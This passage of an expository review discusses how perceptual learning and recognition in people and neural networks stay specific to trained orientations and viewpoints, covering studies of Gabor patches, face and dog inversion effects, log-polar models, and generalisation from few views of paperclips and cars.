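Training on finer differences changed all the layers more, with generally larger increases in the lower layers. This fits reverse hierarchy theory. The order of change also fits the theory, but only for the two finest differences, where the higher layers reached their fastest rate of change before the lower ones. (One sentence in the paper's discussion gives the opposite order, but the reported results support this one.) Across all conditions, however, a layer's position explained only about 0.3% of the variation in when it changed fastest, while the fineness of the judgement explained about 40%.

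The kind of image also mattered. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network either on Gabor patches or on pairs of blended faces, where it had to judge which face looked more masculine. They repeated the training, freezing more of the lower layers each time, and compared accuracy at the step where the fully trainable network had reached 95%. Freezing the first two layers was enough to impair learning considerably on the Gabor patches, whereas learning on the faces suffered significantly only when they froze at least the first four.

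Wenliang and Seitz calculated Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a layer's responses distinguish neighbouring tilts. Fine training changed the first layer's weights a lot but did not visibly increase its Fisher information. The increase was largest in the top layers, around the trained tilt. It dropped about 20 degrees away from that tilt, but some remained out to 90 degrees. This helps explain why transfer was partial, and why the network did better on patches turned by 45 degrees than by 90.

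The researchers also used the network to address a disagreement between two laboratories that had trained monkeys to judge tilt. One found that training changed how V1 cells responded to tilt, while the other found almost no change. The first laboratory's monkeys had learned to judge differences of around 1 degree, and the second's only differences of about 3 to 7 degrees. In the network, the slopes of the second layer's response curves changed after training at 1 degree but not at 5 degrees. Precision could therefore explain much of the disagreement, although the laboratories' methods also differed in other ways. The second laboratory also found fewer V1 cells that preferred the trained tilt, a loss that the network did not show.

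After coarse training, the network's learning was still partly specific, even though its early layers showed no changes tied to the trained orientation. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning may therefore not be enough to make a skill transfer to new orientations, since the later layers and the readout can tie the skill to the training images by themselves.

The findings about layers depend on how Wenliang and Seitz trained the network and measured its changes. The network can do the task very well when only the readout learns. Wenliang and Seitz used a small learning rate to keep training stable on the fine judgements, and they note that this shifted more of the change to the lower layers. The layer that changed most ranged from the first to the third, depending on the formula used to measure change, but the general effects of precision and image type held under the other formulas. All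 2,880 conditions started from the same pre-trained weights, so another network might behave differently. Wenliang and Seitz call their comparisons with people and monkeys mostly qualitative.

### A small network trained from scratch

A year earlier, in *Hidden Layers in Perceptual Learning*, Cohen and Weinshall had obtained some of the same effects with a far simpler network, which had two layers of filters, a readout and 8,846 adjustable values. The network started from random weights, without pre-training, and learned its features from the task images. They repeated each experiment with 32 new networks.

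Cohen and Weinshall trained a network to detect whether a grid of 49 short lines contained one with a different tilt. The network learned quickly when the odd line differed by 30 degrees and slowly when it differed by 8. When they then swapped the tilts of the odd line and the background, the skill transferred better in the 30-degree version than in the 8-degree one. Starting with the easy version also lowered the final error rate on the hard version by 1.5 percentage points and cut the total number of training steps by more than half.

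Cohen and Weinshall's other task used Gabor patches and came closer to the human experiments on precision. They trained networks on tilt differences of 16 or 30 degrees and tested transfer at each. As in people, test difficulty mattered more than training difficulty, though both had an effect. Even on the easy test, the network needed some more training before the benefit showed. Turning the patch by 90 degrees harmed performance more than moving it to another corner of the image. The network did better on a turned patch in a new corner than in the old one. Cohen and Weinshall suggest this may be because two similar skills interfere when the network learns them at the same place.

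The "hard" difference here is 16 degrees, which is larger than the coarsest difference Wenliang and Seitz used, 10 degrees. A rule that linked transfer to a fixed number of degrees therefore couldn't cover both networks, but a rule that linked it to difficulty relative to what each network can distinguish might.

The experiments show that this kind of specificity requires neither pre-training nor many layers. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because a network trained on only one orientation has had no training signal to build features for any other. AlexNet's specificity after fine-tuning is more surprising, since it already had features for other orientations from pre-training on photographs containing edges at every angle.

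### The shape of transfer between 0 and 90 degrees

*Profiles of visual perceptual learning in feature space* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured learning at 0, 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 degrees from the trained stimulus. Fifteen people practised with gratings and fifteen others with pictures of a computer-generated face. The gratings rotated in the image plane, while the face rotated in depth, from one side towards the other. All participants saw two images in succession and judged which way the second had turned relative to the first. They trained for twelve days, with 1,200 trials a day, and took tests before training, halfway through, immediately afterwards and a month later.

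In both tasks, the gain was largest for the trained stimulus but significant at every distance from it, including 90 degrees. For gratings, the learning therefore transferred partially, whereas Fiorentini and Berardi had found no transfer. Part of the gain may come from practice during the tests, because each test gave people 320 trials at every distance. The experiment had no untrained group to measure this effect.

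The gain declined differently in the two tasks. With faces, it fell steadily as the view moved away from the trained one, which Shen and colleagues call a monotonic gradient. With gratings, they found a centre-surround profile, in which the gain was high at the trained tilt, dipped at similar tilts and recovered at more distant ones. If the dip is real, performance isn't always most reliable at the tilts nearest to the training images.

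Shen and colleagues fitted two curves to the gains to decide between the shapes, a bell curve and a "Mexican hat", which has a peak surrounded by a trough. For gratings, the Mexican hat fitted better in 13 of the 15 people halfway through training, in 10 immediately afterwards and in 12 a month later. On the average data, the likelihood ratio was about 1,100 to 1 in its favour halfway through, but only 12 to 1 at the end of training. For faces, the bell curve fitted the average data clearly better, but it was the better fit in only 9 or 10 of the 15 individuals. Each curve has three adjustable parameters and only six distances to fit, so the exact shape is uncertain, especially for any one person.

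Gratings and faces differ in both complexity and the kind of rotation. Shen and colleagues therefore trained ten more people on simple wire-like objects that turned in depth. This training produced a centre-surround profile like that of the gratings, which suggests that complexity matters more than the kind of rotation. They speculate that practice with gratings both strengthens and sharpens cells' responses to the trained tilt, and that the sharpening comes at the expense of neighbouring tilts, whereas practice with faces only strengthens the responses.

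They also trained two modified versions of AlexNet, one with seven layers for gratings and one with twelve for faces. In both, five layers started with pre-trained weights and the rest with random weights, so only part of each network was fine-tuned. They trained each version 15 times on differences of 5 degrees.

The face network produced a clear monotonic gradient. For the grating network, the two curves fitted the average result almost equally well, with the Mexican hat explaining 98.4% of the variation and the bell curve 98.3%. But the Mexican hat fitted better in 13 of the 15 runs, so there may be a small, consistent dip.

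A further check weakens the case that the images caused the difference. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the face network on gratings, the bell curve fitted significantly better. Gratings therefore produced differently shaped generalisation profiles in the seven-layer and twelve-layer networks. Shen and colleagues take this as support for their models, because they had designed each one to imitate the brain areas they thought its task involves. But it also means that the design of the network helped to produce the profile, so the human results remain the better evidence that complexity matters.

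Wenliang and Seitz found more transfer at 45 degrees than at 90, which looks more like a steady decline. But they tested only two untrained angles, so they could have missed a dip closer to the trained tilt.

### Geometry as a rival to precision

*The asymmetric transfers of visual perceptual learning*, a study in the journal *eLife*, proposes that transfer depends on what kind of geometrical property people learn to judge, rather than how precisely they must judge it. The idea draws on the nineteenth-century mathematician Felix Klein, who ranked properties by the changes they survive. In a photograph taken at a slant, the lines on ruled paper are still straight but may no longer be parallel. Stretching the paper evenly in one direction keeps the lines parallel but can change their angles to other lines. Straightness is therefore the most stable of the three properties, followed by parallelism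 and then relative orientation.

In one experiment, 45 people trained on one of three judgements. They had to find a bent line, a pair of lines that weren't parallel, or the more clockwise of two lines. The researchers measured thresholds for all three judgements before and after training, with these results:

| Trained judgement | Straightness | Parallelism | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness | improved | no significant change | no significant change |
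| Parallelism | improved | improved | no significant change |
| Orientation | improved | improved | improved |

Learning transferred from less stable properties to more stable ones, never the other way. An experiment that measured reaction times gave the same pattern. Repeated testing is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have improved the other judgements of people who trained on straightness.

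The pattern is also evidence against the precision account. Before training, people could detect smaller angles when judging straightness than when judging orientation, yet training on the coarser orientation judgement helped them judge straightness.

Fine-tuning the network designed by Wenliang and Seitz produced a similar asymmetry. Training on orientation transferred most and training on straightness least, even though the angles in the orientation task were twice as large as those in the other tasks. The effect was modest, as the stability of the trained property and that of the tested property each explained less than 5% of the variation in final accuracy.

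*eLife* published the reviewers' objections to the first version. One reviewer offered a simpler explanation, that judging whether a line is bent requires people to ignore its overall tilt, so practice at it doesn't help them judge tilt. The researchers replied that judging parallelism also requires people to ignore overall tilt, so this explanation can't account for the lack of transfer from straightness to parallelism. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the reviewer's explanation for the orientation task.

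The same reviewer thought it was an overstatement to say the network explained the mechanism, and the researchers agreed. Training on orientation transferred most widely, even though it changed the first two layers most, where one would expect learning to be narrow. The researchers replied that learning in the lower layers could be specific to a particular location or orientation and still help with judgements of more stable properties.

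The other reviewer found the data striking but "almost too clean", and doubted that the pattern would hold for more varied images. In the reaction-time experiment, for example, the parallelism and orientation tasks both essentially involved rotating one set of lines by a fixed amount. In response to a request for tests within a single property, the researchers added an experiment in which the lines moved to a new place on the screen. Learning about straightness transferred fully, while learning about the other two properties transferred only partly. However, the difference between straightness and orientation, the most and least stable properties, was not statistically significant.

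The study largely doesn't address the original finding about gratings. The lines in the threshold experiment appeared at random tilts throughout, so it couldn't test whether learning at one orientation transfers to another. Varied training can also widen transfer by itself. When a grating turns by 90 degrees, people still judge its orientation, so the stability of the judged property doesn't change. The researchers acknowledge that their theory covers only geometrical shapes, and that earlier experiments with Gabor patches didn't compare properties of different stability.

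Precision is also hard to compare across the three judgements. Wenliang and Seitz compared half a degree of tilt with 10 degrees, which lie on the same scale. But a 5-degree bend in a line and a 5-degree difference between two separate lines may not require equal precision from a network or a person. The *eLife* results are evidence against precision as a general law of transfer between tasks, but they don't show that it is unimportant within one task.

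One could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of one network on each judgement at a single orientation, using several angle differences, and then testing every copy at other orientations with every difference. If precision determines transfer, how small the angle differences are in the test should predict how well all three judgements transfer to a new orientation. If stability determines transfer, straightness should transfer best even when the test is equally difficult for all three.

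## Tilted and upside-down objects

Unlike stripes, most objects have a right way up, and photographs usually show them that way. The inversion effect is the drop in recognition when a picture is upside down. People show it for many things they normally see upright, and most strongly for faces.

Yin (1969) demonstrated the difference with a memory test. People studied a set of pictures, then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had studied from each pair. *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special* (Diamond and Carey, 1986) reports that inversion lowered participants' scores by more than 25 percentage points for faces, but by only 2 to 10 points for houses, aeroplanes, bridges, costumes and stick figures.

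In this test, people who were tested on upside-down pictures had also studied them upside down, so they never had to match an inverted face to an upright memory. Their general skill at telling faces apart, built up over years of seeing faces upright, failed to transfer.

Diamond and Carey traced the difference to the kind of detail that distinguishes one face from another. All faces share a layout, with two eyes above a nose above a mouth, so individual faces differ in small departures from it, such as wide-set eyes. Diamond and Carey call these departures second-order relations. Landscapes have no common layout, and people can tell them apart by the rough arrangement of rocks and trees. When 16 students took Yin's test, inversion lowered their accuracy from 90% to 71% for faces and from 88% to 79% for landscapes. Diamond and Carey proposed that people need expertise to use second-order relations,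 and that this expertise works poorly on inverted pictures.

### Dog experts

If the proposal is right, inverting pictures of dogs should reduce dog experts' accuracy as much as inverting faces reduces everyone's. Diamond and Carey first tested 16 experts, whose accuracy on dogs fell from 78% to 66% with inversion. This drop was larger than in two groups of students, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The photographs showed three breeds, but 11 of the experts specialised in only one of them and the other five in none. Diamond and Carey therefore repeated the experiment with 16 specialists in sporting dogs, who had worked with dogs for 31 years on average, and tested them only on Irish setters and cocker spaniels.

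| Pictures and people | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, everyone | 88% | 65% |
| Dogs, experts | 81% | 59% |
| Dogs, novices with sets of the same size | 73% | 71% |
| Dogs, novices with smaller sets | 79% | 81% |

This time the experts' loss on dogs was about as large as the loss on faces, and significantly larger than the novices' loss on dogs. However, the experts were not significantly better than the novices on upright dogs in sets of the same size. Diamond and Carey attributed this to age, since the experts averaged 64 and the novices were undergraduates. Without older novices for comparison, the experiment can't show how much the experts had gained on upright dogs, or how much of that gain failed to transfer to upside-down ones.

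Later evidence is mixed. *Beyond perceptual expertise* (Harel, Kravitz and Baker, 2013) notes that Robbins and McKone failed to replicate the result with dogs. But *Inversion Impairs Expert Budgerigar Identity Recognition* (Campbell and Tanaka, 2018) found a face-like effect in people who could identify individual budgerigars. Most of the supporting evidence comes from memory tests, as *Complexity Gates the Emergence of Visual Expertise* points out, so inversion may affect how experts retrieve pictures from memory rather than how they see them.

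### Inherited and added specificity

A fine-tuned network may have inherited part of its preference for upright objects from pre-training. Let $U_0$ and $I_0$ be its accuracy on upright and inverted images before fine-tuning, and $U_1$ and $I_1$ its accuracy afterwards. The inherited gap is $U_0 - I_0$. Fine-tuning adds

$$(U_1 - I_1) - (U_0 - I_0) = (U_1 - U_0) - (I_1 - I_0),$$

which is the gain on upright images minus the gain on inverted ones. If a network goes from 80% to 95% on upright kettles and from 70% to 75% on inverted ones, its final gap of 20 points is half inherited and half added.

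In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) tested pre-trained networks without fine-tuning them, so their results concern only what a fine-tuned model inherits from pre-training. They rotated the objects in depth rather than in the image plane. Fifteen people and a range of networks sorted pictures of 176 computer-modelled objects into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a coloured mask to limit further processing.

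People were more accurate than the networks, though accuracy fell at similar angles in both. The networks tended to share errors with one another but not with people. The training objective explained about 20% of the variation in performance between networks, the number of training images about 15% and network size about 5%, while the type of architecture mattered little. Inherited sensitivity to rotation therefore seems to depend more on how a network was pre-trained than on its design. Al-Tahan's thesis, *Invariant Object Recognition in Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, gives a fuller account and reports that other changes, especially changes of scale, also reduced the networks' accuracy. The conference paper reports the best results for semi-supervised training and the thesis for unsupervised training, so it is unclear which objective helps most.

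Ollikka and colleagues cite work by Abbas and Deny, who found that networks coped well with rotation in the image plane if their training had included rotated images. Networks did worst when objects were rotated 90 degrees from their usual pose, not 180, possibly because a quarter turn swaps vertical and horizontal edges and a half turn does not. Testing only with upside-down images may therefore miss the hardest angle.

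In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only the readout to distinguish faces from objects. Inverting new face pictures lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 points, while no network did worse on inverted objects.

Fine-tuning can't have made the features more specific, because it never changed them. But the gap may not come entirely from the original features, since the new readout could have learned to rely on those that respond mainly to upright faces. Training another readout on inverted faces would show whether the features also distinguish inverted faces from objects.

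A second experiment gives more direct evidence of inheritance. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained the same five designs on a smaller collection, with or without pictures of animals, and trained the readouts as before. In ResNet101, the inversion effect for faces was 26.5 points with animals in the pre-training and 17.6 without. The readout training was the same, so the difference probably came from the pre-training. But the other four designs showed no significant difference, and one of them had no significant inversion effect for faces in either version. The readouts also only had to tell faces from objects, which is much easier than telling two people apart.

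### Networks trained on faces, objects and birds

In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham varied how fine a distinction the network had to learn. They first trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, from random weights on 500 categories of inanimate objects. They then fine-tuned every layer of separate copies on objects, bird species, individual birds or the faces of individual people.

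The photographs of individual birds covered only 30 birds, so the researchers ran the experiment twice. In one version, each network learned 260 classes, without individual birds. In the other, each learned 30 classes with 100 images per class. During fine-tuning, the researchers tilted the images at random by up to 40 degrees in either direction, so the networks trained on tilted images but not on upside-down ones.

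The test used new photographs of the classes, arranged in 1,500 pairs from the same class and 1,500 from different classes. Both pictures in a pair were upright, or both were inverted. Each pair's similarity was the cosine similarity between the two pictures' features in the network's next-to-last layer, which is high when the features have similar proportions. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen same-class pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-class pair. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because the test doesn't use the readout, an unsuitable readout can't explain a drop in the score. Nor can a failure to retrieve pictures from memory.

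Yovel and colleagues expressed the loss from inversion as Cohen's $d$, a difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores:

| Trained and tested on | Each class is | Loss with 260 classes ($d$) | Loss with 30 classes ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | a kind of object | 2.53 | 1.84 (not significant) |
| Birds | a species | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| Faces | one person | 5.94 | 7.34 |
| Birds | one bird | not tested | 4.79 |

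The loss was much larger for faces and individual birds than for objects and bird species. The losses for faces and individual birds did not differ significantly.

The researchers split the test pairs into 30 batches, scored them all with the same network, and measured the spread between batches. These values of $d$ express the drop in score after inversion relative to that spread, not in percentage points, which is partly why they look large. They don't show how much the drop would vary if someone fine-tuned the network again.

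Yovel and colleagues also tested every network on every kind of image. A network showed an inversion effect only for the kind of image it had been fine-tuned on. Neither the face network nor the network trained on bird species showed one for individual birds.

To separate 30 similar birds, a network needs features that respond to small differences between them. Fine-tuning develops these features on roughly upright birds. Learning to separate people or species doesn't require the same features. A network that can barely distinguish individual upright birds also has little accuracy to lose when the birds are upside down.

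When dog or bird experts showed an inversion effect as large as the one for faces, psychologists often took it as evidence that one general mechanism handles every kind of expertise. The networks are a counterexample, because separate systems, each specialised for one kind of image, produced similar effects. The result suggests that expertise produces specificity when it involves fine distinctions between images in a limited range of orientations. It doesn't show that the brain uses separate systems, and Yovel and colleagues point out that people learn about faces and objects together. As with the gratings, the networks trained on the finest distinctions were also tested on the finest distinctions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of training and testing.

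The object network was fine-tuned only on categories it had already learned, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the network before any training on faces. It showed no inversion effect for faces, which suggests that face training added most of the gap between upright and inverted faces. However, if its accuracy on faces was close to chance, the test could have missed a small advantage for upright faces that existed before face training.

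### How the gap grows with training

Yovel and colleagues found the same pattern with 30 and 260 classes, and concluded that the amount of training did not determine the size of the inversion effect. But a later study from the same group, *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026), suggests that the effect grows with training. The researchers trained 1,224 copies of VGG-16 on different numbers of upright faces and tested them on pairs of photographs of new people. The gap between upright and inverted AUC was 0.018 after hundreds of training images, 0.089 after thousands and 0.18 after tens of thousands.

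Most of the increase came from better performance on upright faces, while performance on inverted ones levelled off early. Jeter and colleagues similarly found that people transferred less of their skill after longer practice. The earlier networks may not have shown the trend because even the smallest face set had 3,000 images, or because the test used people the networks had learned to identify.

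Guy and colleagues don't state whether their networks started from random or pre-trained weights. Either way, the gap was close to zero after fewer than ten images, so training on upright faces must have produced nearly all of the gap they measured later. They also cite work by Dobs and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues, in which networks trained on inverted faces did better on inverted faces than on upright ones. The direction of the gap therefore depends on the orientation of the training images.

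### Rotation on a log-polar map

Gahl, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects*, looked for a cause in how the eye and brain lay out an image. Their network, LPNet, receives pictures that are sharp where the eye is looking and increasingly blurred further out, as on the retina. A log-polar transform then rearranges each picture roughly as the brain maps the visual field onto V1.

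The transform describes each point by its distance $r$ from the centre of gaze and its angle $\theta$ around that centre. *Reproducing sensory induced hallucinations via neural fields* (2022) gives the map as

$$re^{i\theta} \mapsto (\log r, \theta).$$

The horizontal position on the new map is $\log r$, and the vertical position is $\theta$. A circle around the centre of gaze becomes a vertical line, and a ray from the centre becomes a horizontal one. Enlarging the picture multiplies every $r$ by the same number, which moves everything sideways by the same amount. Rotating the picture adds the same angle to every $\theta$, which moves everything up or down.

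Suppose someone looks at the nose of an upright face. Measured anticlockwise from the right, the eyes are at 60 and 120 degrees and the mouth is at 270. Tilting the face by 15 degrees moves them to 75, 135 and 285. The pattern shifts up the map but keeps its spacing, and the network's filters still detect it because they apply at every position.

Turning the face by 180 degrees moves the eyes to 240 and 300. The mouth would move to 450, but the map ends at 360, so it reappears at 90. The mouth was above both eyes on the map and is now below them. Each feature still looks the same, but their arrangement has changed. Gahl and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the second-order relations that experts depend on.

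Cottrell, Kulkarni and Gahl (2024) explain in *Euclidean coordinates are the wrong prior for models of primate vision* that with the map, moving an object sideways in the original picture no longer produces a simple shift, so the model has to look at several points on the object to compensate.

Gahl and colleagues trained LPNet and an ordinary network of the same design from scratch on images tilted by no more than 15 degrees. They increased the number of classes in stages from 4 to 128 (117 for dog breeds). They measured the share of upright accuracy that inversion removed, which is one minus the transfer index. In both networks this share was much larger for faces than for everyday objects, and it grew with the number of classes. LPNet lost almost as much on car models and dog breeds as on faces. The ordinary network lost more than LPNet and got only about 4% of inverted faces right.

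Part of the growth may come from the measure, because the lowest realistic transfer index falls as the number of classes rises. This can't explain the difference between faces and objects at the same number of classes, but the choice of images might, because the researchers picked objects that people see at many angles, such as ladles and screwdrivers. Houses help test this explanation because they are normally upright, but the network had to recognise them only as houses, not tell them apart. Performance fell slightly more for houses than for the other objects and much less than for faces, so how finely the network has to distinguish images probably matters too.

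The ordinary network also showed an inversion effect, so the log-polar map isn't necessary for one. The map mainly makes the performance loss smaller and closer to that of people. Gahl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that LPNet uses the arrangement of features. Because they trained it from scratch, their experiment also can't separate inherited specificity from specificity added by fine-tuning.

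The model's inversion effect disappeared on Yin's original task, in which the faces are new to the viewer. Cottrell and Kapoor (2025), in *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces*, stored LPNet-style features of new faces with some random noise, then tested whether the model recognised them. It made few errors even on inverted faces, because the stored and tested features were nearly the same. The inversion effect returned only when they used upright faces to train the next-to-last layer as an attractor network, which pulls its activity towards familiar patterns. The model therefore needed a learned bias towards upright faces, in addition to the log-polar map, to reproduce Yin's result.

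## New viewpoints

When an object turns in depth, the parts a learner saw before may no longer be visible. People seem to cope with this easily when they have already seen the object from many sides. When they learn a new object from only a few views, they too recognise it best from angles close to those views.

### How people recognise newly learned objects

Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, taught people several new shapes at one orientation each, then had them practise naming the shapes at several others. At first, people took longer the further a shape was from the orientation they had studied. After extensive practice, they named the shapes almost equally fast at every practised orientation. When they then saw the same shapes at new orientations, their response times rose again, and rose more the further the shapes were from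 the practised orientations. People had apparently stored several views of each shape, and mentally rotated a new view to match a stored one. If they had learned a description that didn't depend on orientation, it would have worked at the new orientations too.

Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, describe how Tarr extended the procedure from rotation within the image plane to rotation in depth, using cube-like objects. The objects shared similar parts in different arrangements, so people couldn't identify one by a single unusual part. Again, practice removed most of the differences in performance between familiar viewpoints. People then took longer to name the objects and made more errors the further an unfamiliar viewpoint was from the nearest familiar one. This resembles the steady decline that Shen and colleagues found with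 faces.

Bülthoff and Edelman (1992), in *Psychophysical support for a two-dimensional view interpolation theory of object recognition*, asked whether the brain stores an object as a series of flat snapshots or as something like a three-dimensional model. They favoured snapshots, with the visual system filling in the views between them. Related experiments reviewed by Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr also support the snapshot account. Seeing depth with both eyes only partly helped people recognise objects from new views, and turning an object in depth harmed recognition more than distorting its flat image did. The second result is hard to explain if people match three-dimensional models, because turning a rigid object doesn't change its three-dimensional shape.

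Other experiments found no dependence on viewpoint. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, cite work by the psychologist Irving Biederman and colleagues, whose participants recognised line drawings of new objects equally well from different viewpoints. The objects were made of geons, simple solid parts such as bricks and cylinders. Tjan and Legge object that researchers on both sides had drawn conclusions about the brain without measuring how much the views of their objects differed in ways that mattered for the task. Recognising objects with distinctive parts may require only one view of each, while recognising bent wires may require many.

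The effect of viewpoint also depends on how fine the distinction is. According to Bülthoff and colleagues, people's errors and response times often don't depend on viewpoint when they name an object's everyday category, such as "cat", but normally do when they identify one of several similar objects with the same parts. Telling kettle A from kettle B is the second kind of task, so even people might struggle with turned kettles if they had seen only the front views.

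People have already seen familiar objects from many sides, so it is hard to tell whether their invariance to viewpoint is example-based or intrinsic when they are tested on those objects. A fair comparison between people and a narrowly trained network would therefore use objects new to both and show both the same few views.

### Between the trained views and beyond them

Suppose the kettle shop photographs each kettle from the front, at 0 degrees, and again after turning it by 60 degrees. Recognising a kettle at 30 degrees then requires interpolation between the two trained views, while recognising it at 90 degrees requires extrapolation beyond them. A view from above is a harder case of extrapolation, because it involves rotation around a different axis from the one used in training.

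Theories of recognition predict different results on these three tests. If the learner has built a full three-dimensional model of the object, it should do well on all of them, except where the viewing angle hides parts it needs. If it only compares the new picture with the nearest trained view, its success should depend on the distance to that view, whichever way the object has turned.

A third possibility, which Shimon Ullman and Ronen Basri proposed, is that the learner combines the trained views. Ignoring perspective, take a point on the kettle at horizontal position $x$ and depth $z$, measured from the axis on which the kettle turns. After a turn of $\theta$, its horizontal position in the photograph is

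$$u_\theta = x\cos\theta + z\sin\theta,$$

and its height is unchanged. The photograph at 0 degrees gives $x$, and the one at 60 degrees then gives $z$. Substituting these into the equation produces the positions in other views:

$$u_{30} = 0.58\,u_0 + 0.58\,u_{60}, \qquad u_{90} = -0.58\,u_0 + 1.15\,u_{60}.$$

The same weights work for every point that is visible in the photographs. A learner that combines views in this way can therefore extrapolate to 90 degrees as well as interpolate to 30. It fails when the camera moves up, because the height of a point in the picture then depends on its depth, and both training photographs show every point at the same height. (Bülthoff and colleagues note that a version which mixes horizontal and vertical positions could handle this case too, because the horizontal positions reveal the depth.)

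View interpolation, the theory that Bülthoff and Edelman favoured, predicts a more gradual decline. The learner compares a new view with every stored view, gives each comparison a score that falls off along a bell curve, and adds up the scores:

$$f = \sum_i c_i\, e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from stored view $i$, $c_i$ is the weight of that view and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. The learner recognises the object if $f$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the stored views are at −15 and +15 degrees, the weights are 1 and $\sigma$ is 15 degrees. Views at 0 and 30 degrees are both 15 degrees from the nearest stored view, but $f$ is 1.21 at 0 degrees, because both stored views contribute equally, and 0.62 at 30 degrees.

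### What networks do with a few views

Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how networks handle changes in viewpoint using 10,000 generated "paperclips", bent wires with eight corner points each. A wire hides very little of itself as it turns, so almost all the change in the image comes from the geometry of the rotation. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, to give each paperclip its own label, using views from rotation around a single axis. Their description of the method doesn't specify whether the network started from random or pre-trained weights, so the experiment is evidence about learning from few views and not specifically about fine-tuning.

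With one or two training views, the network recognised a paperclip only near those views. With three or more, spaced evenly around the circle, it also did much better on the views between them than matching to the nearest view would predict. It interpolated better than it extrapolated. When the training views were at −15 and +15 degrees, for example, it was more accurate at 0 than at 30, though both are 15 degrees from the nearest training view.

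The network generalised worst when the paperclip turned around an axis it had not turned around in training. This remained true with twelve training views and all 10,000 paperclips, the setting that gave the best results. One of the new axes tilts the object within the image plane, so learning how an object looks from many sides doesn't by itself prepare a network for a tilted camera. Siddiqui and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the training images but did not tilt them.

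These results are evidence against a full three-dimensional model, which would have handled the new axes, and against the linear combination of views, which should extrapolate around the trained axis. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the networks fit none of the existing theories. However, they tested a version of view-matching that compares a picture with only the nearest training view. View interpolation adds the contributions of several views, so it also predicts that the networks do better at 0 degrees than at 30. Some of the networks' behaviour may therefore be closer to the theory of human recognition than the paper's conclusion implies.

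Training on more paperclips improved generalisation to new views of each one. Siddiqui and colleagues infer that the network had learned something about rotation that different paperclips share. The pattern held for two other types of network and for untextured computer models of chairs. A shop that fine-tunes a network on two kettles gives it almost no chance to learn such shared features, so the network would have to get them from pre-training.

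### Learning a viewpoint from other objects

A network might have seen many objects from the side, but never a particular object from that angle. Madan, Henry and colleagues studied this case in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, using a dataset of rendered street scenes called Biased-Cars. Each image shows one of five car models from one of five 18-degree ranges of viewpoint between front and side, giving 25 combinations.

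Madan and colleagues reserved five combinations for testing, one from each row and column of the grid of car models and viewing directions. A network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to recognise the Thunderbird from the side. It had to identify both the car model and the direction. The researchers varied the number of combinations in training but kept the number of training images at 3,400, which would allow 680 images per combination with five combinations and 170 with twenty.

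They also used iLab-2M, which contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They chose six categories, including buses, planes and tanks, and six directions around the turntable, with 70,000 training images. They trained all their networks from scratch so that biases in pre-training data could not affect the results. The experiment therefore does not show how much a broadly pre-trained network would benefit from the same treatment.

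In both collections, networks that had seen more combinations did considerably better on combinations they had not seen and somewhat worse on new pictures of those they had. The measure was the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two tasks, which is low if either accuracy is low. Accuracy on a single task didn't always rise with each added combination.

The smallest training sets show why variety helps. If each car appears from only one direction, and each direction goes with only one car, the car's identity predicts the direction perfectly. A network can then use the same cue to recognise both the car and the direction, and training does not penalise it for treating "Thunderbird" and "front" as one thing. Adding images of the Thunderbird from another direction breaks this one-to-one match.

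Madan and colleagues also tested whether more combinations helped simply by including views closer to the missing ones. They started with the combinations closest in angle to the missing ones and added more distant ones in order. Performance on the missing combinations still improved. In a further test, the networks had to name cars viewed from between the side and the back, angles from which the training images showed no cars. Networks trained on more combinations again did better. This test is closer to the kettle shop example, where no photograph shows any kettle from the side.

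The network's design also mattered. One version shared layers between the two tasks until close to the end, while another used separate layers for each. The two did about equally well on familiar combinations, but the separate version did much better on those missing from training. Size doesn't explain the advantage, because a separate network with an eighth as many units still beat a wide shared one.

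Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the last layer of image filters. For each unit in that layer, they averaged its activity for every combination of car and direction, scaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and found the car to which it responded most. If $\hat a$ is its average activity for that car and $\bar a$ its average for the others, its selectivity for category is

$$S_c = \frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a}.$$

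Its invariance to viewpoint, $I_v$, is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity for the preferred car. The specialisation score is $\sqrt{S_c I_v}$, so a unit needs both properties to score well. Two invented units illustrate the difference:

| Activity for preferred car, from front to side | Average for other cars | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
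| 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Both units distinguish their preferred car from the others on average. But the second is almost silent when that car appears from the side, so a readout that relies on it will fail there. (A unit that responds mainly to a viewing direction gets the corresponding score with the roles of car and direction exchanged.)

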